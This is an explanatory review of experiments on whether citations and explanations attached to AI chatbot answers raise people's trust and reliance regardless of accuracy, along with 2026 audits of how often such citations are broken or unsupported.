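# Do citations make people trust AI answers whether or not they are accurate?

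## Trust, reliance and the earlier experiments on AI explanations

Many AI chatbots and search assistants attach citations to their answers, usually as small numbered links to web pages. Suppose someone asks one where Albert Einstein was born. It answers "Munich" and adds a link to a real biography, which says that he was born in Ulm in 1879 and that his family moved to Munich in 1880. The person notices the link, does not open it, and writes down Munich. The link may have made the wrong answer look researched, but opening it was also the quickest way to find the error. Researchers have run experiments on both possibilities, and their results conflict.

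*Trust* is how believable or reliable a person says an answer is, usually on a rating scale. *Reliance* is what the person does with the answer, and experimenters usually measure it by whether the person's final answer matches the AI's. Someone in a hurry can rate an answer low and copy it anyway. *Over-reliance* means following the AI when it is wrong, while *appropriate reliance* means following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Citation support* means that the cited source backs the claim. This is separate from whether the claim is true, since a mistaken source can fully support a false claim and a true claim can cite an unrelated page.

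Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that the definition of appropriate reliance judges people by luck. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and an unsure person defers to it on the one question it gets wrong, the definition counts a sensible decision as a failure. They would instead call reliance appropriate when the AI could be expected to do better than the person. That seems a fair way to judge a person, but the cruder definition is still useful for comparing two ways of displaying answers over many questions, because it shows which display leads people to accept more wrong answers.

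More trust is not bad in itself. In a hypothetical example, an AI gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and we count how many of them people accept.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | All answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No citations | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Citations that help people discriminate | 77 | 8 | 85 | 89 |
| Citations that make every answer look better | 68 | 17 | 85 | 71 |

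Acceptance rises from 70 to 85 in both rows with citations, and a survey that measured only trust might well show the same increase for both. The harm appears only in the column for wrong answers. It can also be missed if only overall accuracy is measured. In the last row, people accept seven more wrong answers than they did without citations, but they still make one more correct decision overall because most of the AI's answers were right to begin with.

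### What an experiment can vary

An experimenter can vary whether the answer is right and, independently, what kind of citation comes with it. With the Einstein question the combinations look like this:

| | No citation | Supporting citation | Irrelevant citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ulm" (right) | Answer alone | A biography that gives Ulm | A page about Ulm's football club |
| "Munich" (wrong) | Answer alone | A mistaken page that gives Munich | A page about Munich's beer gardens |

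Comparing an irrelevant citation with no citation shows the effect of simply having a citation. Comparing a supporting citation with an irrelevant one shows whether the citation's content matters to people. Over-reliance can appear only in the bottom row, where the answers are wrong, so a study that uses only right answers cannot detect it. The link in the opening example fits none of these columns because the page is relevant to the claim but contradicts it. Some experiments use such links, which are the ones readers gain most from opening.

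### Explanations that persuade

Before assistants cited web pages, researchers asked much the same question about explanations, the highlighted words or short rationales that an AI system displays next to its recommendation. They hoped nonsensical explanations would make people suspicious of the recommendation. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether they did in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*

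Bansal and colleagues started from a flaw in the earlier studies. Explanations did raise people's accuracy in those studies, but the AI was much better at the task than the people were. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51.1%, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. When the gap is that wide, people can improve just by copying the AI, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show whether the explanations helped them understand anything. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unassisted person. Blind copying would then help people little, and a person and an AI together could beat either one alone.

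The tasks came from three datasets. In Beer and Amzbook, participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative. The AI got 84% right, while people in pilot tests got 87% right on Beer and 85% on Amzbook. The third dataset, LSAT, had 20 four-option reasoning questions like those in the American law school admission test. The AI got 65% of these right and people got 67%. The researchers recruited 1,626 crowdworkers and ended up with about 100 in each condition. They paid participants for each correct answer and told them after every item whether they had been right. On the review tasks, they also paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which participants could not reach by always copying the AI.

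Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score and nothing more. The remaining groups saw an explanation as well:

- **Top-1** explained only the recommended answer. For reviews, this meant coloured highlights on the words that had counted most towards the AI's prediction.
- **Top-2** also gave the case for the runner-up.
- **Adaptive** switched between the two, giving the case for the runner-up only when the AI's confidence was low.

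For the reviews, another group saw adaptive explanations with phrases a researcher had picked by hand. For the LSAT questions, no software could produce reasonable explanations at the time, so the researchers condensed explanations from a preparation book and wrote arguments in the same tone for the wrong options. So whenever the AI recommended a wrong option, participants read a competent argument for it.

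Help from the AI raised accuracy. On the Beer task, people who saw only the recommendation and the confidence score averaged 89%, against 82% for people working alone and 84% for the AI. The relative gains over unassisted workers were 2.2% on Amzbook and 20.1% on LSAT. Adding explanations did not detectably improve accuracy further. People shown Top-1 explanations averaged 88% on Beer, which was not significantly different from the result with confidence alone (p = .24), and the differences on Amzbook (p = .22) and LSAT (p = .64) were not significant either. Adaptive and handpicked explanations did no better.

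The flat averages were the result of two opposing effects. Top-1 explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right, but lowered it on Beer and LSAT when the AI was wrong. A review has only two possible labels, so anyone who rejects a wrong one is correct, and the drop in accuracy on Beer is therefore entirely over-reliance. On Amzbook, however, when the AI was wrong, people with Top-1 explanations were 5% more accurate than people who saw only the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suspect that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on Amzbook unaided, so participants learned to discount its advice. About 30% of Amzbook participants reported mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 23% on Beer and 11% on LSAT.

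Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations make people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it is correct. Their data support this on two of three datasets, but the study tested few wrong answers despite its many participants. The AI was wrong on eight of 50 reviews (84% accuracy) and on seven LSAT questions, so the particular content of a few items could have affected the result. Later work still supports the conclusion, including a 2025 finding that explanations written by language models also increase over-reliance.

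The participants' own ratings are just as relevant to citations. On Beer, 70% of the people who saw handpicked adaptive explanations called the AI's assistance useful, against 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The figures were 65% against 49% on Amzbook and 63% against 45% on LSAT, where the explanations also came from a person. Yet the people who saw these explanations were not significantly more accurate on any of the three tasks.

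Even an explanation with no content may persuade people. Psychologists had earlier tested this at a library photocopier, where a researcher with a small job asked people waiting to use the machine if she could go first. 60% agreed when she gave no reason, 93% when she gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies", and 94% when she said she was in a rush. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. A placebic explanation, named after the placebo, has the form of a reason but no content. Thirty people used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for an imagined mother who disliked salad. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw placebic ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

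Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of ten in the placebic group and all ten in the group with real explanations. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, while four people in each of the other two groups did. The groups were tiny, everyone in them had a background in IT, and Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests. The study also did not measure over-reliance, because the salad was not a wrong answer. The same design can be applied to citations, with irrelevant citations in place of placebic explanations. Eiband and colleagues recommend that future studies use a placebic group as a baseline, to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its mere presence. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), where an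 AI assistant taught people chess concepts, most explanations likewise raised users' satisfaction regardless of their quality or correctness.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, instead attribute the disappointing results to the tasks researchers chose. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they stand to gain from being right. Reading the AI's rationale for an LSAT question takes about as much work as reasoning through the question, so the explanation saves no effort, and people who don't feel like working simply accept the AI's answer. If the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check, they argue, over-reliance should fall.

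They tested this with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, that path ran through a wall. In the first of five studies, with 340 people, the drawn path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares (an estimated difference of 1.74 on the scale of their statistical model, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 2.76). It made no clear difference in the small mazes or in the medium ones, where they had also predicted a reduction.

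The later studies changed how hard the explanations were to check and how much people earned for correct answers. When the researchers wrote the path in words ("left, up, right, up"), people over-relied about as much as with no explanation. When they turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. Raising the bonus for a correct maze from one cent to fifty cents also reduced over-reliance.

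The result for the written directions is evidence against the idea that the mere presence of an explanation raises reliance. People given a tedious explanation followed wrong suggestions no more often than people given none. But Vasconcelos and colleagues had deliberately removed features known to affect trust and had given everyone practice rounds with feedback, which few chatbot users get. The bigger difference from Bansal's experiment is that the explanation of a wrong maze answer always showed the error, while the explanation of a wrong LSAT answer was an argument written to sound right. This difference may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies.

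Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the Bansal study, turned the point into a general rule: an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They reviewed 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and in all five people and AI together beat either alone. Only three of the other 24 showed such a gain, and in all three people also got it from seeing the AI's recommendation and confidence without an explanation. The match is almost suspiciously neat, and Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves when the outcomes were already public. The mechanism is still plausible, because a person can check a path drawn through a maze in seconds, even when finding one would take a long search.

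One of their examples is a question about Einstein's birthplace. An AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that says where he was born, so the reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. In another example, an AI wrongly labels a film review as positive. It highlights real words of praise, but the review ends by calling the film terrible, and the reader has to read the whole review to find that out. Both explanations highlight text, but only the first lets the reader check the AI's answer without redoing the task.

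A citation looks like the biography, because the AI has already done the slow work of finding a relevant page and the reader only needs to open it and look for the claim. That check establishes citation support, but whether the claim is true also depends on the page, which is why Fok and Weld specify a trusted source. The path was drawn on top of the maze and the highlighted sentence appeared next to the answer, whereas a numbered link shows nothing from the source until somebody clicks on it. The person who wrote down Munich learned no more from the link than users of the nutrition app learned from "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

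## The case that citations raise trust whether or not they are accurate

A numbered link can raise trust even if nobody opens it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) explains this with two older ideas. The first, from the philosopher Annette Baier, is that trusting someone means not monitoring them. A driver who trusts a mechanic doesn't stand over the repair. A citation gives readers a way to monitor the AI, and knowing that they could check may reassure them enough that they never do. The second is the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principle of social proof, that people take other people's behaviour as a guide to their own. A citation suggests that somebody outside the AI system agrees with the answer, and it can do so even if the reader doesn't know who that is or what they wrote.

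Trusting a citation without checking it is often sensible. A human author who cites a page that doesn't support the claim risks embarrassment when somebody looks it up, so the citation is some evidence even for a reader who skips it. Readers who bring the same habit to AI answers will trust an answer more when it has citations. Accurate and inaccurate citations will raise their trust equally, because they don't check them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, call this effect a "veneer of rigor".

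If citations raise trust whether or not they are accurate, the effect is widespread. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran thousands of real search queries through Google and found references on 50% of its AI answers about Covid and 92% of those on other topics. Most interfaces also do little to encourage people to check the references. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), a study of 1,517 references in nine chat systems, concludes that current designs often reduce them to "static decorations".

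### Do citations raise trust at all?

In March 2024, Ding and colleagues recruited 303 people online and asked each to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. Every answer a participant saw had the same number of citations, either zero, one or five. The researchers found citations by searching Google for pages that matched the finished answer. Some participants got those results, which the researchers called valid, although nobody verified that the pages supported the answer. Others got random links from searches for earlier participants' questions, and these would nearly always be irrelevant. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

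Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Both groups with citations gave significantly higher ratings than the group without, and the difference between one citation and five was not significant. Answers with citations took slightly longer to appear because of the Google search, and the delay itself may have made the chatbot look more diligent.

The statistics treat roughly 3,000 ratings as independent pieces of evidence, but they came from only about 300 people. Somebody who habitually gives nines will give ten of them, and the last nine add little to the first. A standard correction multiplies the variance of an estimate by

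1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

where *m* is the number of ratings per person and *r* is the correlation between two ratings from the same person. If *r* is 0, the factor is 1 and nothing changes. If *r* is 1, the factor is *m*, as if each person had given a single rating. Ding and colleagues do not report *r*, so the table below assumes a value of 0.3 purely as an illustration. With ten ratings per person the factor is 3.7, and standard errors grow by its square root, about 1.9. The estimates come from a regression that adjusts for age, education, politics and other characteristics.

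| | Effect on trust (10-point scale) | Reported standard error | Standard error if *r* = 0.3 | 95% interval if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid citations, compared with none | +0.394 | 0.091 | 0.174 | +0.05 to +0.74 |
| Random citations, compared with valid ones | −0.268 | 0.087 | 0.168 | −0.60 to +0.06 |

The effect of a citation remains statistically significant after the correction, and would for any *r* up to about 0.44. The penalty for random citations is no longer significant after the correction, and would lose significance at any *r* above about 0.16. The published version of *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* links to the data, so anyone can replace the assumed *r* with the real one.

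Li and Aral's experiment was much larger and gives some idea of how much the correction matters in practice. In March and April 2024 they showed 4,927 American adults answers to nine set questions on topics such as gun control, immigration and vaccines. The answers were copied word for word from Google's AI search. 785 people saw them with reference links, 814 saw them without, and the rest saw versions that tested other features of the display. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the five ratings after reversing the one for bias.

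References raised this average by 0.091 points. The reported standard error of 0.020 again does not account for each person rating nine answers. Li and Aral also ran a test that does account for this. They reassigned people to groups at random 500 times and counted how often chance produced a gap as large as the real one, which gave a p-value of 0.030. For a gap of 0.091, that implies a standard error of about 0.042, twice the reported figure, and an *r* of about 0.4. If Ding's participants were equally consistent in their ratings, the citation effect in that experiment would only just remain significant.

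References probably raise trust, but the effect in the larger study is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Highlighting uncertain statements in colour had a larger effect, lowering trust by 0.157 points. References made a significant difference on only three of the nine topics (police oversight, inflation and jobs lost to AI), and not on the others, including gun control, immigration, healthcare and taxes. *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025) likewise found no significant effect when 66 people with liberal or conservative views rated answers to political questions. An experiment that small could easily miss an effect the size of Li and Aral's, but citations may also do little for answers on which people have already made up their minds.

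### Does it matter where the citation leads?

Ding and colleagues write in their abstract that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random". However, their regression does not directly compare random citations with no citations. Adding its two coefficients (0.394 and −0.268) suggests that random citations raised trust by only 0.126 points on a ten-point scale. They report no standard error for this sum, but it is probably close to the 0.09 of the other two estimates because the groups were similar in size. If so, the gain could easily be chance even before any correction. The unadjusted averages suggest a larger gain of around 0.25, which could also be chance after the correction. The paper's only direct comparison is limited to random citations that people checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was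 not significant (p = 0.38).

That looks bad for the headline claim, but the way the website displayed citations makes the claim more believable. Valid and random citations both appeared as plain numerals, and the web address appeared only when a participant hovered over the numeral. Participants did that for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. For the rest, they had no way to tell a random citation from a valid one.

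This makes the penalty for random citations hard to explain. If it came entirely from the roughly 10% of answers that people checked, those answers would have had to lose nearly three points each. But the checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. Participants who had checked a random citation didn't rate later answers significantly lower either. Most of the penalty is therefore probably due to chance differences between the 87 people who got random citations and the 110 who got valid ones. If so, random citations raised trust about as much as valid ones did, but the design nearly guaranteed that result. The experiment shows that people seldom look at citations, but it provides much less evidence about how they react when they see a bad one.

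Li and Aral's participants could click on the links and read the pages. For seven of the nine questions, the researchers prepared a second version of the answer, replacing one reference with a bad one and changing nothing else. The new link was broken in five answers and led to an irrelevant page in two. Each person in the reference group saw three of these altered answers, chosen at random.

Trust in the altered answers was 0.021 points lower (standard error 0.014), which is not a significant difference. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.048 to a gain of 0.006, so a single bad reference could still cancel about half of the 0.091 points that references add. The reassignment test gives a p-value of 0.408 for the same comparison, which implies a standard error nearer 0.025 and a possible loss of 0.07, or about three-quarters of what references add. For the two answers with an irrelevant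 page, the interval runs from a loss of 0.14 to a gain of 0.12, so irrelevant citations might have no effect or might cancel the whole benefit of having references.

One bad link was also easy to miss. People who had references averaged only about a third of a click more per page than people who had none, so on most pages they probably opened no links. Aral and colleagues later summarised the experiment as showing that references raise trust "even when those links and citations were incorrect or hallucinated". That is too strong, because the experiment tested only one bad reference per answer, but it fits the votes in *Search Arena* (2025), where supporting and irrelevant citations predicted users' preferences almost equally.

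### Does checking lower trust?

Participants in the Ding experiment who checked a citation tended to rate the answer lower. Checking may have reduced their trust, as the abstract seems to imply, or people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check its sources, as we would expect if trust means not monitoring. The data cannot separate these explanations because participants chose whether to check. Both may be true, since a doubter who finds an irrelevant web address has a reason to lower the rating further.

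One comparison suggests that checking by itself does little to lower trust. The researchers assigned the number of citations at random, and 59 of the 101 people who saw five citations checked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one. If checking greatly lowered trust, the group with five should have given lower ratings, but its average was slightly higher. This is weak evidence, because the extra citations might have raised trust enough to hide a loss from checking. A better test would require a random half of the participants to open the sources. It would also need a stricter measure than Ding's, which counted hovering over a citation number as checking even though this showed only a web address.

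### What happens when the answer is wrong?

Ding and colleagues did not record whether GPT-4's answers were true. Li and Aral never changed the text of an answer, but two of their nine answers contained errors. When asked about government policy to fight inflation, Google's AI recommended higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Inflation was one of the three topics on which references significantly raised trust. As in the Einstein example, anyone who opened the link could have found the mistake. But this is only one answer, and references made no significant difference to trust in the other flawed answer, which was about vaccines.

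In June 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026) showed 5,151 American adults who regularly used AI a screenshot of a single chatbot exchange. The exchange was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The researchers gave some participants a right answer and others a wrong one, such as advice to water the plant every day or to start the drug at five times the correct dose.

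The screenshots also differed in what came with the answer. Some had source icons beneath it, and others had source icons and wording that expressed high or low confidence, such as "Plant experts agree". The rest had one of three displays of the AI's confidence, or nothing extra. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5, learned whether the answer was right, and rated their trust again.

Before they learned the truth, people who saw source icons alone trusted the chatbot about 0.16 standard deviations more than people who saw its confidence as a percentage. Neither display with sources produced significantly more trust than the answer alone. This counts against the idea that any sign of a source raises trust, though an effect as small as Li and Aral's would be hard to detect here. Scores for giving people enough information to judge the answer ranged from 3.34 out of 5, for a confidence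 rating in a speech bubble, to 3.50, for sources combined with confidence wording.

Participants were poor at spotting errors, rating the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong ones at 3.63. Once the researchers told them which answers were right, their trust in right and wrong answers differed by almost two standard deviations, and the type of display no longer had a significant effect. This is not surprising, because a source icon is a clue to whether an answer is right, and people who have just been told the truth don't need the clue. Chatbot users rarely get such a correction right after reading an answer, so the ratings participants gave before learning the truth are a better guide to ordinary use.

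The comparisons between displays pool right and wrong answers, so they do not show whether source icons made people trust the wrong ones more. Participants also could not open the sources in a screenshot, and Warren and colleagues did not vary how good the sources were. The three experiments therefore covered these combinations:

| | Accuracy of the answers | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Unknown | None, pages from a matching search, or random pages |
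| Li and Aral | Fixed text, with known errors in two of nine answers | None, Google's own references, or the same references with one broken or irrelevant |
| Warren and colleagues | Right or wrong, assigned at random | None, or source icons that nobody could open |

None of the three studies compared a supporting citation with an irrelevant or contradictory one for the same wrong answer. They also measured trust rather than reliance, so they did not test for over-reliance.

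## The case that sources help people tell right answers from wrong ones

A wrong answer is usually harder to support than a right one. Almost any biography of Einstein gives Ulm as his birthplace, so an AI that answers "Munich" will have trouble finding a page that supports this. A citation that really supports an answer is therefore evidence that the answer is true.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, an AI system that answers dermatology questions and cites medical texts. For 154 of the 192 multiple-choice questions, most of the physicians who read the citations judged that at least one supported CORA's answer. CORA was right on 143 of those 154 questions (92.9%), but on only 25 of the other 38 (65.8%). Someone who relied on the supported answers would usually be right.

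### What people did with the answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured reliance directly, starting with a study of 16 people answering questions with ChatGPT. One question involved doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, and ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. One participant accepted its answer at first, then checked the sources, noticed the error and got the question right. Participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources.

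The main experiment, in August 2024, had 308 American participants. Each answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question they saw one prepared response from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right four times and wrong four times. Each response gave the answer alone or with a paragraph of explanation, three links, or both. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web, and nobody told them whether Theta had been right. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta.

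| Added to the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In Kim and colleagues' study, explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, much as they had in Bansal's experiment. Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers by about six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten. The difference between the two effects was significant (p = .002), but Kim and colleagues do not report that the rise for right answers was significant on its own.

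People agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Many participants would therefore have picked the wrong option without help from Theta, so some of the 78.2% is coincidence and not over-reliance. This coincidence doesn't explain the ten-point drop, because the researchers randomly assigned the types of response to the questions.

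The last row is the closest to ordinary use because chatbots usually explain their answers. Wrong answers with explanations and sources misled people about as often as wrong answers alone, which suggests that the sources roughly cancelled the harm done by the explanations. Explanations can still help when the AI is usually right. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted at the same rates, they would have answered 74% of questions correctly with explanations and sources, 69% with sources alone and 63% with neither.

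Sources led fewer people to accept Theta's wrong answers, but made those answers look better justified. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised participants' average confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, though some of them had rejected Theta's answer and had good reason to feel confident. Participants' ratings of how well Theta had justified its wrong answers also rose, from 2.81 to 3.90. An experiment that measured only trust, as Ding's and Li and Aral's did, could have recorded harm here even though over-reliance had fallen. This may explain part of the conflict between the two bodies of research.

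### Did people need to open the links?

Kim and colleagues counted a click on at least one link as checking. Of the 308 participants, 189 never checked, and people checked only about a quarter of the answers that had links. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they clicked a link, 24.2% if they had links but didn't click, and 19.5% if they had no links.

As in Ding's experiment, participants chose whether to check, so these figures cannot show how much clicking helped. Those who clicked may have been more careful people who would have done better anyway, while others may have skipped the links because they already knew the answer. Even people who opened a link gave the wrong answer 63% of the time.

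Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Show me the evidence* that, with so few clicks, the benefit may have come from the credibility of the linked sources rather than their content. Credibility alone seems unlikely to help with wrong answers, because a respected name under a wrong answer should make people more likely to believe it. However, Theta's links showed their full web addresses, which can include the page title, so some participants may have learned something without clicking. The gap between 24.2% and 19.5% is also small enough that it could be chance.

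In their own experiment, Warren, Shklovski and their co-authors put the evidence one click away in the same window and removed the names of its sources, so participants could not rely on a familiar name. The 208 participants mostly said the evidence was the most useful information they had for judging an AI fact-checker, whether or not the AI was right.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked participants to judge details that an AI had extracted from science articles. About 30% of the details were wrong. People who saw three relevant passages from the article were about as accurate as people who had the whole article, and they were faster. People who saw an AI-written explanation missed more of the errors. This fits the argument that supporting material helps when it makes checking easy, but these participants had been told to look for errors, which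 chatbot users seldom are.

Law, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chatbot claims about website traffic in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*. In two experiments with 90 people each, citations to the underlying calculations made right claims seem more accurate and wrong ones less accurate. However, the display had already marked the wrong claims in red, so this is only weak evidence that people can use citations to find errors themselves.

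### How often could a real citation expose an error?

All of Theta's links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. To get links for the wrong answers, Kim and colleagues asked the AI search engine Perplexity why the wrong answer was correct, and it still returned pages like these. A participant who doubted a wrong answer therefore had a good chance of finding a page that contradicted it. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or junk links would presumably not help, and might make wrong answers look more trustworthy.

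Several audits from 2026 show how often the citations in real systems meet this standard. The easiest test is whether a link works. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, counted a link as broken if it returned an error or failed to connect. They counted a broken link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. Some real pages never enter the archive, so a few of the links counted as invented may once have worked.

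Other audits used AI judges to compare claims with the pages cited for them. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) checked 761,495 citations this way in answers to questions from online forums. It also rated whether the type of source suited the subject. For example, a personal blog would fail on a medical question. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested the long reports that AI research agents write after many searches. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) covers citations to biomedical papers. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) looked specifically for cited pages that contradicted the answer.

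| Audit | Models | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Ten search and research systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Broken links | 5–18% of links, depending on the system |
| Rao and colleagues | The same ten | Apparently invented links | 3–13% of links |
| Seo and colleagues | Ten models from five providers, including GPT-5 | Claims that distort the cited page or do not appear in it | 30.6% of citations (12.3–44.9% by model) |
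| Seo and colleagues | The same ten | Unsuitable types of source | 27.1% of citations |
| Onweller and colleagues | Eleven commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Claims that the cited page does not support | 23–61%, depending on the model |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Three models that anyone can download | Real papers that support the claim only partly, or not at all | 46.7% partly, 15.9% not at all |
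| Walters and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna and six configurations of downloadable models | Answers that a cited page contradicts | 1.0–9.4% of answers, depending on the model |

Broken links seem fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of broken ones fell below 1%. Unsupported claims are harder to fix. In the commercial models that Onweller and colleagues tested, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page often didn't support the claim. When the researchers raised the limit on GPT-5.4's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%.

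The exact rates depend heavily on method. Onweller and colleagues treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, and counted a claim as unsupported if the AI judge was uncertain. Seo and colleagues could retrieve only 58.3% of the web addresses their models cited. In *OpenBioRQ*, the share of papers that did not support the claim was 15.9% according to one AI judge and 10.6% according to a second.

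Most of these audits group pages that contradict a claim with pages that merely fail to support it, although a contradiction is much more useful to a reader who opens the link. They also don't report results separately for wrong answers, which are the ones that matter for over-reliance.

Walters and colleagues asked models about facts that had changed after their training, such as which club a footballer plays for, so that a model relying on its memory would give an outdated answer. When they asked for sources, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to pages that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers. Readers who clicked the citations on outdated answers would usually have found the error. This supports the view that sources help, though 33 citations is a small number, and the researchers had made sure that a page with the current fact was always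 among the search results.

Opening a link can also make a wrong answer seem correct. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues got an answer from GPT-5.6 Luna that named Alex Chriss as PayPal's chief executive, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over. The answer cited an outdated article on PayPal's own website, so a careful reader who opened the link would have found an authoritative source that supported the error.

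### When the citation seems to support a wrong answer

The full study by Chanda and colleagues shows how experts behave in such cases. They gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each, for a total of 736 decisions. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and decided whether to change their own. The researchers highlighted relevant sentences and hid the names of the sources. The physicians had to rate every passage before they could continue, so they couldn't ignore the citations as most of Kim's participants did.

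Participants' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. No group saw CORA's answer without citations or simply had a second chance to think, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the citations.

Chanda and colleagues then looked at the decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both. When only CORA was right, physicians switched to its answer in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%), a share called *relative AI reliance*. When only the physician was right, physicians kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%), a share called *relative self-reliance*. Physicians with perfect judgement would score 100% on both measures, while physicians who always copied CORA would score 100% on the first and zero on the second.

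The averages hide a large difference between answers that seemed to have support and answers that didn't:

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer (relative AI reliance) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept their own right answer against CORA's wrong one (relative self-reliance) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

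When a citation seemed supportive, physicians usually switched to CORA's answer whether it was right or wrong. They corrected 93 errors this way and abandoned 15 right answers, so relying on apparent support helped about six times as often as it hurt. This is the strongest case for citations. But relying on apparent support gave physicians little protection when CORA was wrong and its citations looked good. Of CORA's 24 wrong answers on the 192 questions described earlier, 11 had a citation that most of the physicians judged supportive.

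The 92.0% in the last column is partly due to physicians' reluctance to change their minds. When no citation seemed supportive, they kept 23 right answers, but they also kept 33 wrong ones that CORA could have corrected.

The comparison for relative self-reliance is based on only 48 decisions. The 95% interval runs from 17% to 53% when a citation seemed supportive and from 79% to 100% when none did. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the gap's size is very uncertain.

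A more serious problem is that the researchers did not assign support at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have rated them more generously, and those sure of their own answer more strictly. This could produce the pattern in the table even if the citations changed nobody's mind. Difficult questions could also produce it, if a tempting wrong option both matched the medical texts and made physicians doubt themselves. Chanda and colleagues told the physicians to judge support separately from correctness, but people may not be able to do this reliably. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, another study of physicians, found no correlation between their satisfaction with AI answers and objective measures of citation quality.

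An outdated textbook can support a wrong answer, just as PayPal's old article did. But Chanda and colleagues also argue that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer, so they treat apparent support for one as an illusion. If some of CORA's passages did support wrong answers, the physicians read them correctly and would have needed better sources, rather than closer reading, to avoid the mistake.

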